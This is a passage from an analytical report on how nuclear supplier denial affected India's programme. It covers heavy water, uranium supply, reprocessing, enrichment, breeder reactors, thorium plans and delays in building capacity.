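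India started three reactors outside safeguards: Madras 1 in 1983, and Madras 2 and Dhruva in August 1985. An article in *Foreign Policy* added up India's known production and imports of heavy water and subtracted what the reactors needed and had lost. It found India short of 68 tonnes of unsafeguarded heavy water in 1983 and 293 tonnes in 1985, and put the largest plausible error in its estimates at roughly 60 tonnes. It concluded that India had either taken heavy water from its safeguarded stocks or secretly imported it, probably from China.

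India and China both denied the secret import, and India also denied taking anything from inspected stocks. Neither government published figures to support its denial. Taking heavy water from inspected stocks would have been more serious, because it would have broken India's safeguards agreements. A secret purchase from China would not have broken them, because neither country had joined the NPT or accepted the NSG's guidelines.

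The Wisconsin Project later said it had shipping declarations, company audits and diplomatic cables showing secret deliveries of Chinese, Soviet and Norwegian heavy water. According to these papers, India received at least 80 tons of Soviet and 26.5 tons of Norwegian heavy water between 1983 and 1989. India denied ever importing heavy water secretly.

The Norwegian part of the claim has the best support. Norway confronted India with official records of one shipment and tried to get its heavy water back, but announced in 1992 that it had no legal way to do so. If the other papers are also genuine, the 1986 article was right about secret imports but wrong about the Soviet Union, which it had described as keeping strictly to its export rules. The Soviet and Norwegian deliveries would still cover little more than a third of the shortage the article calculated for 1985.

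A 1988 report by India's Comptroller and Auditor General also points to a shortage. As the Wisconsin Project describes it, the report put total heavy water production from 1978 to 1986 at about 190 tons. The four reactors outside safeguards needed 600. The 190 tons excludes Nangal's output since 1962, but at 10 to 12 tonnes a year Nangal could not have made up the difference. India therefore probably could not have filled all four reactors from its own plants, wherever the rest came from.

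The heavy water shortage ended when newer plants started operating. By the mid-1990s the Wisconsin Project estimated annual production at 366 tons, nearly half of it from two plants, at Manuguru and Hazira. Around then, India agreed to sell South Korea 100 tons for nearly $23 million. In 2013–14 it exported about $16 million worth to France and to the United States, which had supplied the heavy water for CIRUS in 1960. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, now ranks India as the world's largest producer.

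### Uranium and fuel fabrication

Uranium mining began in 1967 at Jaduguda, in what is now the eastern state of Jharkhand, and a mill opened there a year later. The ore is only 0.05 to 0.06 per cent uranium, so the mill needs about two tonnes of rock for each kilogram of uranium.

The more serious problem was the quantity of uranium India could produce. A new mine opened at Narwapahar in 1995, but it sent its ore to the same mill, which can produce about 200 tonnes of uranium a year. India did not open a second mill, at Turamdih, until 2008. Nuclear Engineering International says that a 700-megawatt PHWR needs about 125 tonnes of fuel a year, which suggests roughly 40 tonnes for a 220-megawatt unit. One mill could therefore supply about five of the smaller reactors at full power. India had twelve PHWRs by the end of 2000, and in the years before the 2008 exception many of them ran well below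 capacity for lack of fuel.

A third mining centre, at Tummalapalle in the southern state of Andhra Pradesh, opened in 2012. Figures for India's current production are unreliable. The World Nuclear Association reports an announcement in July 2015 of a record annual output equal to 1,062 tonnes of uranium, but also gives production for 2015 as 385 tonnes. The lower figure is more plausible, because the three mills the Association lists could together produce only about 610 tonnes a year.

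Geologists have found much more uranium. Shekhar Basu, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission in the 2010s, recalled that when he joined the programme people spoke of about 60,000 tonnes. By January 2021 the official estimate of uranium in the ground was almost 293,000 tonnes, all of it expensive to extract. In about 2017 the Department of Atomic Energy hoped to be self-sufficient within fifteen years, but in August 2026 the Press Information Bureau said India still needed imports to supplement its low-grade ore.

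Many of the obstacles to uranium mining are domestic. In the north-eastern state of Meghalaya, which has some of India's larger deposits, residents have opposed mining for decades. The state government cancelled the mining company's lease in 2016, and the company closed its project office there in 2018 after an attack on three officials who were collecting samples. Local opposition has also held up a mine in Telangana. Supplier denial did not cause these problems, but it prevented India from importing uranium to make up for them.

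Turning the uranium into fuel was much easier. The Nuclear Fuel Complex at Hyderabad, which dates from 1971, purifies the concentrate from the mills, makes fuel for the PHWRs, and produces zirconium tubes, an item on the NSG's trigger list. Since 1975 it has also made the fuel elements for Tarapur, so India needed to import only enriched uranium for that station, not finished fuel.

The main PHWR fuel plant at Hyderabad was built to produce 1,250 tonnes a year and made 1,512 tonnes in 2016–17, far more than the reactors needed. A second complex, at Kota, began work in May 2026 and can add as much as 500 tonnes a year. India's fuel plants can use much more uranium than its own mines can supply.

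### Reprocessing

The cut-off hurt reprocessing least, because India already had the Trombay plant and engineers trained there. India had no reason to buy a foreign plant and accept the NSG's conditions.

India opened a plant at Tarapur in 1979 to reprocess used fuel from power reactors, and another in 1998 at Kalpakkam, the site of the Madras station. A new plant replaced the one at Tarapur in about 2010. The Kalpakkam plant and the new Tarapur plant can each process 100 tonnes a year. The Trombay plant, which has traditionally served the weapons programme, can process 60 tonnes a year from research reactors. Sethna claimed that India could build small plants more cheaply than other countries, and that the Trombay plant had cost less than half the estimate for a similar one abroad.

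India has not always been able to use this capacity. An accident closed the Kalpakkam plant from 2003 to 2009. The World Nuclear Association estimates that the two plants for power-reactor fuel actually process about 115 tonnes a year, which yields some 400 kilograms of plutonium. Nuclear Engineering International put the total India had reprocessed by about 2017 at only 250 tonnes, little more than two years' work at that rate. If both figures are roughly right, the plants ran far below their present rate for most of their history.

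A larger plant for both heavy-water and light-water fuel is under construction at Tarapur. Nuclear Engineering International expects it to help treble India's capacity.

### Enrichment

India had little civil need for enrichment, since its PHWRs ran on natural uranium and foreign suppliers provided enriched fuel for Tarapur. It developed enrichment mainly for a nuclear-powered submarine, whose reactor has to be compact and therefore needs enriched fuel.

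Accounts differ on when India began working on centrifuges to enrich uranium. South Asian Voices' *Reactors, Reprocessing, Centrifuges* dates the first research to 1972, two years before the test. *文献紹介；インドのウラン濃縮計画* (Kobayashi, 2007), a Japanese summary of a report by the physicist M. V. Ramana, dates India's interest to the late 1970s. A pilot plant was running at Trombay by 1985, and India announced its first success in 1986. The larger Rare Materials Plant, at Rattehalli near the southern city of Mysore, opened in about 1990, or about 1992 according to the World Nuclear Association. Corrosion and broken equipment repeatedly interrupted its operation.

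The plant eventually served its naval purpose. A prototype submarine reactor ran at Kalpakkam for several years from 2003, and the reactor of India's first nuclear submarine, *Arihant*, started up in 2013. A second submarine entered service in 2024. The plant also supplies research reactors, but it has been too small to supply even the two old reactors at Tarapur.

India publishes almost nothing about the plant's capacity, so outsiders estimate it indirectly. Ramana (2004), in *An Estimate of India's Uranium Enrichment Capacity*, assumed that India had already enriched enough uranium for the submarine prototype and worked out from that how large the plant must be. He warned that the uncertainties were large and offered the result only as a sense of scale.

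Later estimates relied partly on satellite images. In December 2013, Albright and Kelleher-Vergantini reported in *Construction Finishing of Likely New Indian Centrifuge Facility at Rare Materials Plant* that India was finishing what was probably a second centrifuge building near Mysore. They warned that it could produce more uranium for weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *India expands nuclear weapons site* (2013). In June 2014, the defence analysts IHS Jane's said the expanded plant could make twice as much weapons-grade uranium as India's planned submarines needed, according to The Japan Times' *India expands uranium enrichment* (2014). Satellite images can show a building's size but not how many centrifuges it holds or how well they run, so these are estimates of the most the plant might produce.

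The World Nuclear Association expects the expansion to raise the plant's capacity to about 25,000 separative work units a year, the standard measure of enrichment. A single large light-water reactor needs several times as much.

In 2011, India announced a much bigger enrichment complex in the Chitradurga district of Karnataka, for civil and naval use. An environmental tribunal ordered a temporary halt to major construction in August 2013. Nuclear Engineering International described the complex as under construction in about 2017, but the World Nuclear Association still calls it planned. None of India's enrichment plants is under international safeguards.

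It is unclear how far these plants depend on foreign components. As late as 2014, outside analysts were urging supplier governments to watch for Indian companies trying to buy dual-use goods for the plants.

### The Fast Breeder Test Reactor

India's small breeder reactor is the clearest example of how a refusal could change a design. India wanted breeders for the second stage of its three-stage plan and turned to France, which was already running an experimental one called Rapsodie. According to *IGCAR Facilities*, a history by India's nuclear regulator, AERB, France agreed to hand over the Rapsodie design, train the operators and give technical help, while India would be responsible for building the reactor and making it work. French companies also taught Indian ones to make the critical components.

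The reactor was to be built at Kalpakkam, at what is now the Indira Gandhi Centre for Atomic Research (IGCAR). India adapted the design of the French reactor Rapsodie, which produced heat but had no steam generator. India added one, along with a small turbine, so that its engineers could learn to run a complete power plant. Safety reviewers also influenced the design. The designers wanted to leave out a system for flooding the reactor with sodium, its liquid-metal coolant, after a leak, but they restored it after an intense debate.

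A small fast reactor loses many neutrons through its surface, so a large share of the atoms in its fuel must be fissile. India originally planned to fuel the reactor with a mixture of plutonium oxide and uranium oxide, with the uranium enriched to 85 per cent. Baldev Raj, then IGCAR's director, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that suppliers embargoed the sale of this fuel to India. France did supply uranium for Tarapur in the 1980s, but it was enriched to less than 3 per cent. Suppliers probably treated the two fuels differently because uranium enriched to 85 per cent can be used in a bomb.

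India could not enrich uranium to that level itself, but it had plutonium because it had kept its reprocessing plant. The fuel designers therefore replaced the enriched uranium with natural uranium and raised the plutonium share to 70 per cent of the heavy metal in the fuel. They also chose carbide instead of the usual oxide. Carbide holds more fissile atoms in the same space and conducts heat better, but it catches fire easily and is harder to make.

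No reactor in the world had run on such fuel. Other countries had tested carbides, but with much less plutonium. Raj says that the designers had little published data and only a few measurements of their own, including the fuel's melting point, how well it conducted heat, and whether it would damage the steel tubes around it. Based on this evidence and the foreign tests, the Department of Atomic Energy's safety committee allowed them to use the untested fuel for the whole core. According to the regulator's history, the committee understood how difficult it was to get enriched uranium. The department was judging its own project, and this remark suggests that the lack of an alternative influenced the decision.

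Ganguly, Hegde and colleagues (1986), who had developed the fuel at Trombay, described it as the first mixed carbide used as a reactor's main fuel. The reactor had started up on 18 October 1985 with a small core that could produce only about 10.5 megawatts of heat, about a quarter of the planned 40. According to the regulator's history, the core grew as fuel became available, but more than two decades later it had still not reached its intended final form.

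The fuel performed much better than expected. Its performance is measured by burn-up, the amount of energy a tonne of fuel gives before it has to come out of the reactor. The designers had hoped for 50 gigawatt-days per tonne. Because no one knew how the fuel would behave, they raised the limit in stages, taking samples out at 25, 50 and 100 to check for damage. According to the World Nuclear Association, the fuel eventually reached 165 without any failures.

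IGCAR also reprocessed the used carbide fuel, which experts abroad had expected to be difficult. It built a small plant for this in 2003. *IGCAR successfully reprocesses carbide fuel* (Jagannathan, 2005) reports that the centre recovered pure plutonium and uranium from the used fuel, apparently for the first time anywhere. India made the recovered material into new fuel for the same reactor.

The substitution worked, but it took India away from the oxide fuel it would need for its next, larger breeder, the Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor. That reactor's core is much bigger, so its fuel needs only about a quarter plutonium and no enriched uranium. Science Chronicle (2015) argues that using well-proven oxide fuel in the test reactor could have shortened the development of Indian breeders, and that the 1974 explosion made this impossible. The argument is reasonable as far as fuel is concerned,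 but India still learned how to handle sodium and steam generators from the test reactor, and IGCAR used it to test oxide fuel for the larger breeder.

The test reactor reached its full 40 megawatts in March 2022, more than 36 years after it started, according to World Nuclear News' *Indian test reactor reaches operation landmark* (2022).

### How complete was the replacement?

Gopalakrishnan wrote in 2002 that India had successfully countered the sanctions. Anil Kakodkar, a former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, is more guarded in *How India's autonomous pursuit helped it gain nuclear capability against all odds*. He says denial considerably delayed nuclear power but strengthened India's efforts to become self-reliant. Both are right about the heavy-water reactors, but their claims are harder to accept for uranium and enrichment.

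| | Item | India's own supply | What still comes from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fully replaced** | 220-megawatt PHWRs | From 1983 | Nothing essential |
| | PHWR fuel elements and zirconium tubes | Hyderabad complex, set up in 1971 | Nothing essential, apart from uranium |
| | Fuel for the Fast Breeder Test Reactor | From 1985, with a different fuel | Nothing |
| **Replaced late or on a small scale** | Heavy water | Short in the 1980s, surplus by the mid-1990s | Nothing |
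| | PHWRs of 540 and 700 megawatts | From 2005 and 2021 | Some turbine equipment |
| | Reprocessing | Since 1964, about 115 tonnes a year of power-reactor fuel | Nothing |
| | Enrichment | From about 1990, mainly for submarines | Possibly some components |
| **Never replaced** | Enriched uranium for Tarapur | None | All of it |
| | Large light-water reactors | A design without a site | Russian reactors |
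| | Enough natural uranium for all the PHWRs | Three mills | Fuel for most of the reactors |

India did best with equipment it could build at a modest size and then replicate, such as the 220-megawatt reactor. It also benefited from having decided before 1974 to adopt the PHWR and to build the plutonium plant at Trombay.

India never replaced large light-water reactors or the fuel for Tarapur with domestic versions, but it could still buy both abroad. It could therefore use its small enrichment capacity for submarines without shutting down a power station. It had no foreign supplier of natural uranium for its PHWRs, and the first of them to run on imported uranium, Rajasthan 2, did so only after the 2008 exception.

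## Did denial push India toward thorium, and why is thorium still unused?

India's shortage of uranium led it to thorium, which it had in plenty. The World Nuclear Association attributes the thorium programme to "earlier trade bans and lack of indigenous uranium", but the plan was already twenty years old when the bans began. The bans gave India another reason to keep the plan, because they left most of its PHWRs without a foreign supplier of natural uranium until 2008. They also made the plan harder to carry out, and in October 2026 India still had no power station that ran mainly on thorium.

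### What denial added to the plan

In October 1954 the head of the French Atomic Energy Commission, François Perrin, proposed almost the same sequence as India's (Ramana 2016). France would begin with uranium reactors, add plutonium breeders, and might later replace those with reactors running on thorium. Perrin was interested in thorium because Madagascar, then a French colony, had large deposits.

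India's own fuel resources strongly favoured the plan. *A Strategy for Growth of Electricity Generation in India*, published by the Department of Atomic Energy in about 2003, measured each fuel in gigawatt-years. One gigawatt-year is the output of a 1,000-megawatt plant running at full power for a year.

| Resource | Amount | Use | Potential electricity (gigawatt-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 221 billion tonnes | Coal-fired stations | 44,000 |
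| Uranium | 78,000 tonnes | PHWRs | 420 |
| Uranium | The same 78,000 tonnes | Fast breeders | 54,000 |
| Thorium | 518,000 tonnes | Fast breeders | 358,000 |

In PHWRs, the uranium would fuel 10,000 megawatts of capacity for about 42 years. *Whither Nuclear Power* (2006) likewise puts the limit at about 10,000 megawatts for a few decades. The breeder figures are much more speculative because they depend on India recycling its fuel until it has used 60 per cent of the uranium or thorium, which no country has done on an industrial scale.

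Imported uranium would have been a far simpler answer to the shortage. The department's own paper put the cost of uranium on the world market at about a fortieth that of imported coal for the same energy. But the NSG's rule kept members from selling India uranium for new reactors.

Other countries could get uranium, and most of them lost interest in breeders. South Asian Voices (2026) reports that breeder programmes became less urgent as uranium proved more abundant than expected, and that cost, safety and proliferation concerns also counted against them. France had considered the same three-stage plan as India, but it had access to uranium and built its power stations to use it. This suggests that denial helped sustain India's plan, though it is only one comparison, and India also had far more thorium at home.

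As soon as India could import uranium, its near-term plans turned to uranium, while thorium remained the long-term goal. In June 2009 the Nuclear Power Corporation announced a target of 60,000 megawatts by 2032, including 40,000 from light-water reactors and 7,000 from new PHWRs, all using imported uranium. In 2017 the cabinet approved ten more PHWRs without mentioning the two breeders and the thorium reactor that were in the five-year plan of the time.

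There is little sign that the department ever considered giving up that goal. In a paper of about 2003, it described imported light-water reactors as an addition to the three-stage plan rather than a replacement. The original case for the plan has since weakened. In August 2026 the government told parliament that geologists had established 442,800 tonnes of uranium oxide in the ground, according to Aviation & Defence Universe (2026). That contains about 375,000 tonnes of uranium, nearly five times the amount in the department's table. If India could recover all of it, PHWRs could produce 50,000 megawatts for forty years without breeders or thorium. But much of the ore is low-grade, and India has been slow to mine it.

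### How thorium becomes fuel

Thorium cannot sustain a chain reaction because its atoms do not split readily when a neutron hits them. It is "fertile", which means it can turn into a material that does split.

When an atom of thorium-232 absorbs a neutron, it becomes thorium-233. Nearly all the thorium-233 decays into protactinium-233 within a few hours, and this decays into uranium-233 over the following months. Uranium-233 is fissile, like uranium-235 and plutonium-239, but does not occur in nature. Operators can leave it in the reactor, where some of it splits and produces heat, or take the fuel out and chemically separate the uranium-233 to make new fuel.

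The neutrons for the first step must come from material that is already fissile. Natural uranium is a poor source because a PHWR running on it has few neutrons to spare, and every neutron the thorium absorbs leaves one fewer to keep the reaction going. A reactor can therefore take only a little thorium unless it also uses enriched uranium or plutonium.

India has taken each of these steps on a small scale. According to Nuclear Engineering International, six PHWRs have each run with 35 bundles of thorium oxide since the late 1980s. None of the thorium fuel failed. The bundles also served to even out the power across a new core by absorbing neutrons. India has separated uranium-233 from used thorium and built a research reactor, KAMINI, that runs on it. KAMINI has operated at Kalpakkam since 1996 and was the only reactor in the world with uranium-233 as its main fuel, but it produces only 30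 kilowatts of heat. The Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor, the country's first large breeder, is designed to produce about 40,000 times as much.

### Why breeders come in between

India could in principle use the plutonium from its natural-uranium reactors to start thorium reactors straight away. The objection is that it would then never have very many of them. The most economical thorium reactors, which use slow neutrons, would at best make as much uranium-233 as they burn, leaving no surplus to start new ones. The number of thorium reactors would therefore depend on how much fissile material India had when it switched.

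The second stage of the plan is meant to build up that stock. A fast breeder reactor (FBR) burns plutonium in its core, and a surrounding "blanket" of uranium-238 captures escaping neutrons and turns into more plutonium. Once India has enough breeders, the plan is to replace some of the uranium in the blankets with thorium and collect uranium-233 for the third stage. In August 2026 the government still told parliament that large-scale use of thorium would follow "only after adequate capacity of FBRs is installed".

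Denial made it harder for India to build up its plutonium stock. Nuclear Engineering International says that India's isolation kept it from buying equipment or fissile material that could have put the plan on a realistic timetable. But suppliers would probably not have sold plutonium to a country outside the NPT anyway. The stronger argument is that with imported uranium, India could have run more PHWRs at full power and recovered more plutonium from their fuel. That would also have required more reprocessing, however, and India's reprocessing plants often ran well below capacity for unrelated reasons.

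### How long a breeder takes to fuel another

The speed of the second stage depends on the doubling time, which is how long a breeder takes to produce enough extra plutonium to start another breeder like itself:

Doubling time = plutonium held in the core and the fuel cycle ÷ net plutonium gained each year

The fuel cycle is part of the sum because plutonium in used fuel must cool and go through reprocessing and fabrication before a reactor can use it again. The yearly gain depends on the breeding ratio, the amount of fissile material a reactor makes for each unit it destroys. A ratio of 1.05 leaves a surplus of 5 per cent:

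Net gain = (breeding ratio − 1) × plutonium destroyed each year

A breeder that produces 500 megawatts of electricity needs about 1,190 megawatts of heat at the 42 per cent efficiency the department assumed. Each gram of plutonium destroyed yields about one megawatt-day of heat, so if the reactor runs at 80 per cent of full power on average, it destroys roughly 350 kilograms a year. We also assume, in round numbers, that the core holds 2 tonnes of plutonium and that another tonne is in storage, reprocessing and fabrication.

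The Navhind Times' *India's fast breeder milestone* gives a breeding ratio of 1.03 to 1.05 for the Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor and the next two Indian breeders, which will use oxide fuel. Metal fuel should give a higher ratio because it has no oxygen to slow the neutrons and packs the heavy atoms more closely. The table's ratio of 1.4 for metal fuel is an assumption, because India has never run a power reactor on it.

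| Fuel | Breeding ratio | Net gain a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxide, low estimate | 1.03 | 10.5 kilograms | About 290 years |
| Oxide, high estimate | 1.05 | 17.5 kilograms | About 170 years |
| Metal, assumed | 1.4 | 140 kilograms | About 21 years |

These figures are rough, but no reasonable change in the assumptions would make the oxide reactors breed plutonium quickly. Even if the fuel cycle held no plutonium, the better of the two oxide cases would take more than a century. India can learn how to build and run breeders by using oxide fuel, but these reactors cannot multiply its plutonium fast enough to matter.

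Metal fuel is therefore essential to the plan. The most optimistic Indian estimates put its doubling time as low as six years, which would require a breeding ratio above 1.4 and much less plutonium in the reactor and fuel cycle than the 3 tonnes assumed here. In about 2017, Nuclear Engineering International gave the mid-2020s as the expected date for the first 1,000-megawatt metal-fuelled breeders, but the World Nuclear Association's list of Indian reactors under construction does not include one.

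### The official projection and its critics

The department's long-term projections relied on breeders multiplying quickly. Grover and Chandra, who both worked for the department, estimated in *Scenario for growth of electricity in India* (2006) that by mid-century the country would generate about ten times as much electricity as it did when they wrote. At the time, the department projected 275,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2052, a fifth of the country's total, according to CASI, a centre for the study of India at the University of Pennsylvania. After the 2008 exception, the department raised the figure to 470,000 megawatts.

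Ramana and Suchitra (2009), in *Slow and stunted*, found that the department had not properly tracked how much plutonium would be available for breeders at each point. If India built breeders as fast as projected, new reactors would need plutonium that did not yet exist. The projection also ignored the limits of India's reprocessing plants. When they took both constraints into account, breeder capacity came to only 17 to 40 per cent of the official figure.

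Ramana is a long-standing critic of the programme, but this objection does not depend on one's view of nuclear power, since a reactor cannot start without fuel. The numbers in the previous section lead to a similar result. If India began with three 500-megawatt breeders and doubled its capacity every 21 years, it would reach 192,000 megawatts after seven doublings, or almost 150 years. Plutonium from India's PHWRs would speed this up. But the country's reprocessing plants recover only about 400 kilograms a year from power-reactor fuel, so they would need more than seven years to supply the 3 tonnes for one 500-megawatt breeder.

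India has enough separated plutonium for the Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor and the two breeders due to follow it, according to The Navhind Times. Those two could be running by about 2035 if the government approved and funded them now, but India would have no plutonium ready for a fourth. A plutonium shortage has not yet held back the breeder programme, because India has taken so long to build the first reactor.

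### The Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor

The government approved the 500-megawatt reactor in 2003, and construction began at Kalpakkam in October 2004. The state company BHAVINI is building it to a design by the Indira Gandhi Centre for Atomic Research, which already ran the small test reactor on the same site.

The expected date has moved many times. The table's early figures come from Department of Atomic Energy (2021). Most of the later delays come from *Another delay for India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor* (2025) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of experts.

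| When the forecast was made | What officials expected | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Completion by September 2010 | ₹34.9 billion |
| December 2021 | Completion in October 2022 | ₹56.7 billion |
| March 2023 | Commissioning in 2024 | |
| December 2024 | Commissioning by the end of 2025 | |
| August 2025 | Criticality by March 2026, full power by December 2026 | |
| September 2026 | Completion by March 2027 | ₹81.8 billion, as reported earlier in 2026 |

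BHAVINI began loading fuel in March 2024. The reactor reached first criticality, the start of a controlled chain reaction, on 6 April 2026 (Department of Atomic Energy's *Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor at Kalpakkam, Tamil Nadu attains First Criticality* (2026)), nearly sixteen years after the original completion date.

The reactor had reached criticality but was not yet producing electricity in June 2026, when engineers were still running low-power tests to see whether it behaved as predicted, according to The New Indian Express. BHAVINI planned to start feeding power into the grid in stages from December 2026. DT Next reports that two transmission lines the station needs for safety were not yet in service at the far end, apparently because of a commercial dispute. In a reply of 4 September to a freedom of information request, BHAVINI said it now expects to complete the project by March 2027,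 according to the Hindi news outlet Aaj Tak. The government had told parliament in August 2025 that the reactor would reach full power by December 2026 (Government of India (2025)), so the date appears to have slipped again.

Denial explains only part of this record. The reactor was due two years after the 2008 exception, so its entire delay came after the exception, and in 2025 the official explanation was "first of a kind technological issues". But India had kept the breeder outside safeguards, so NSG members still could not supply it with trigger-list equipment. Indian companies made nearly 90 per cent of its equipment and systems. Business Standard's *Govt allocated ₹81,287 crore to NPCIL in five years* (2026) reports that BHAVINI spent only ₹16 billion of the ₹25.8 billion it received for the reactor over five years, so money does not seem to have been the obstacle recently. Countries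 with full access to foreign suppliers also had long delays and cost overruns with breeders, according to IPFM's *India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor reaches criticality* (2026).

The breeder's estimated cost has more than doubled, but it is still not unusually expensive to build by current Indian standards. At ₹81.8 billion for 500 megawatts, it costs about ₹164 million per megawatt. The two newest PHWRs at Rajasthan have almost the same approved cost per megawatt (₹229 billion for 1,400 megawatts). The comparison is rough because India spent the money over different years.

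Fuel is a bigger problem for the breeder's economics, because India has to reprocess large amounts of used fuel to get the plutonium. *The costs of power* (Suchitra and Ramana 2011) estimated that the breeder's electricity would cost 80 per cent more than electricity from PHWRs. The reactor's expected cost has risen a lot since then, though PHWRs have become more expensive too.

Ramana (2009) argues in *India and Fast Breeder Reactors* that the breeder could also serve a military purpose by converting reactor-grade plutonium into weapon-grade plutonium. If India values that option, it has a reason to keep the reactor regardless of thorium or the price of electricity.

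For now the reactor can contribute little to the second stage, because India must separate the plutonium made in the reactor's blanket before using it. The large plant for reprocessing the reactor's fuel was due in 2014, and IPFM reports that India now expects to commission it in December 2029. The blanket contains only uranium, and the department says it will "eventually" use thorium there but gives no date.

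### The Advanced Heavy Water Reactor

To gain experience with thorium before the breeders were ready, the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre designed the Advanced Heavy Water Reactor. It would produce 300 megawatts, about 60 per cent of it from uranium-233 bred from thorium inside the reactor. Like a PHWR, it uses heavy water as the moderator and holds its fuel in pressure tubes. But the tubes are vertical, and ordinary water boils in them to drive the turbine. This water circulates without pumps, which is meant to keep the core cool even if the station loses power.

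The design would not free India from its shortage of fissile material, because its standard fuel contains plutonium as well as thorium and uranium-233. World Nuclear News' *PFBR's first-of-a-kind issues 'being solved systematically'* says plans for the Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor include a later blanket of uranium and thorium to breed fuel for the thorium reactor, which may therefore depend on breeders. An alternative version would use enriched uranium instead of plutonium, but India would probably have to import the uranium.

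Around 2003, the department planned to begin construction in 2004–05. The date later moved to 2018. In 2026, the World Nuclear Association still did not list the reactor as under construction, even though India had been allowed to import nuclear equipment since 2008.

The expected date for thorium use has also moved later. In about 2017, Nuclear Engineering International reported that the department did not expect significant use before 2050, assuming that metal-fuelled breeders would arrive in the mid-2020s. The official timetable puts large-scale use at least three to four decades after breeders with a short doubling time enter commercial service. India has not begun to build one, so a start in the late 2030s would be quick. If the first did enter service then, large-scale thorium use would begin in about 2070 or later.

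### Thorium in existing reactors

Anil Kakodkar, a former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, now argues that India should not wait that long. He told Business Today in 2026 that the three-stage plan could not get India to its target of 100,000 megawatts by 2047, and that India need not complete the stages in order. He wants to put thorium into PHWRs now and save the resulting uranium-233 for the third stage, while work on breeders continues.

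An American start-up, Clean Core Thorium Energy, has developed a fuel for this purpose. It mixes thorium with HALEU, which is uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 per cent. The enriched uranium supplies the extra neutrons that natural uranium cannot. The fuel would fit India's existing PHWRs, so India would not need a new type of reactor. NTPC, India's large state-owned power company, has an agreement with the start-up to develop manufacturing in India.

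This would remove the long wait for plutonium, but India would depend on foreign enrichment because its own plant is too small. Kakodkar accepts this and says that if India cannot develop a technology in time, it should collaborate with others. India already imports about 70 per cent of the 1,800 to 2,000 tonnes of uranium it needs each year.

The proposal also has a technical weakness. Uranium-233 bred in the mixed fuel would mix with the uranium-235 and uranium-238 from the HALEU. Reprocessing could separate the uranium from the thorium but not the three uranium isotopes from one another, because they are chemically identical. India would therefore recover diluted uranium-233, which would be less useful for starting thorium reactors than the purer material from a thorium blanket in a breeder.

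The Atomic Energy Commission chairman, Ajit Kumar Mohanty, still describes the original sequence as India's policy (Rediff's *India eyes 30 GW private nuclear capacity by 2047* (2026)). If India did adopt the mixed fuel, it would be less exposed to another cut-off than it was at Tarapur. The PHWRs could go back to natural uranium if the HALEU stopped arriving, while the reactors affected at Tarapur need enriched uranium.

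## How much did denial slow India down?

Supplier denial probably delayed India's nuclear program by several years in the late 1970s and the 1980s, and it turned a shortage of domestic uranium after 2003 into a serious loss of electricity. It explains much less of the gap between the capacity officials promised and what India built. That gap was already wide by 1974, and the main constraint in the 1990s was a lack of money.

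### Targets and results

In 1954 Bhabha announced that India would have 8,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 1980. Ramana's *Nuclear Power in India: Failed Past, Dubious Future* (2006) lists the larger forecasts that followed. *Thwarted nuclear ambitions* (2000), from the Indian news magazine Frontline, describes how officials later cut the target for the year 2000.

| When officials set the target | Target (megawatts) | Capacity reached (megawatts) |
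|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 8,000 by 1980 | About 600 in 1979–80 |
| 1962 | 20,000–25,000 by 1987 | About 950 |
| 1960s | 43,500 by 2000 | 2,720 |
| 1984 | 10,000 by 2000 | 2,720 |
| 1990 | 5,700 by 2000 | 2,720 |
| 1994 | 3,720 by 2000 | 2,720 |

Officials made the forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s before India had generated any nuclear electricity, so India's failure to meet them is weak evidence of the effect of denial. The 1984 target is a fairer test because the Department of Atomic Energy set it ten years after the cut-off, for reactors it believed Indian industry could build. India reached 27 per cent of that target. Capacity had grown to about 4,560 megawatts by the end of March 2010.

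Individual reactors also took a long time to complete. Most of the dates below come from *Nuclear Power Generation* (2002), a parliamentary inquiry by the Lok Sabha Standing Committee on Energy. Each period runs from the start of work or financial approval to the plant's opening, so it includes time before construction.

| Reactors | Started or approved | Opened | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarapur 1 and 2 | 1964 | 1969 | 5 |
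| Rajasthan 1 | 1964 | 1973 | 9 |
| Rajasthan 2 | 1967 | 1981 | 14 |
| Madras 1 and 2 | 1967 and 1971 | 1984 and 1986 | 16 and 15 |
| Narora 1 and 2 | 1974 | 1991 and 1992 | 17 and 18 |
| Kakrapar 1 and 2 | 1981 | 1993 and 1995 | 12 and 14 |
| Kaiga 1 and 2, Rajasthan 3 and 4 | 1986 and 1987 | 2000 | 13 to 14 |
| Kaiga 3 | 2001 | 2007 | 6 |

The reactors that India was building or planning when Canada left took much longer to build than Rajasthan 1, as one would expect if denial caused the delay. But construction time then fell to six years while the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rule was at its strictest. Manufacturers had gained experience, and the Nuclear Power Corporation had changed how it managed projects. Its chairman told the committee that it used to employ thousands of small contractors, which "never worked", and now awarded a few large contracts. The time from the pressure test of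 the cooling system to commercial operation also fell, from 854 days at Kakrapar 2 to 161 at Rajasthan 4 five years later.

Load factors also improved without any easing of denial. They were among the lowest in the world until the mid-1990s, which the World Nuclear Association attributes to the technical difficulties of isolation, but rose from 60 per cent in 1995 to 85 per cent in 2001–02. This suggests that denial slowed India mainly by making it solve technical problems on its own, which it had largely done by the late 1990s. Experience could not, however, make up for a lack of uranium.

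### The uranium shortage

India's heavy-water reactors began to run short of uranium in 2003. The fullest account is a 2008 audit by the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, *Management of fuel for Pressurised Heavy Water Reactors*, which strongly criticised the department.

| Financial year | Electricity from PHWRs (billion kilowatt-hours) | Load factor (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–03 | 16.8 | 80 |
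| 2003–04 | 15.3 | 72 |
| 2004–05 | 14.4 | 67 |
| 2005–06 | 15.5 | 64 |
| 2006–07 | 16.0 | 54 |
| 2007–08 | 14.4 | 50 |

India added 1,180 megawatts of these reactors in the five years to March 2007 but generated slightly less electricity at the end than at the start. The last year may have been worse than the table suggests, because dividing output by the 3,580 megawatts that the auditors list gives a load factor of 46 per cent. The auditors may therefore have left out Rajasthan 2, which was under repair. They put the total loss over five years at 21.8 billion kilowatt-hours, more than the reactors had generated in 2002–03, and valued it at ₹59.9 billion.

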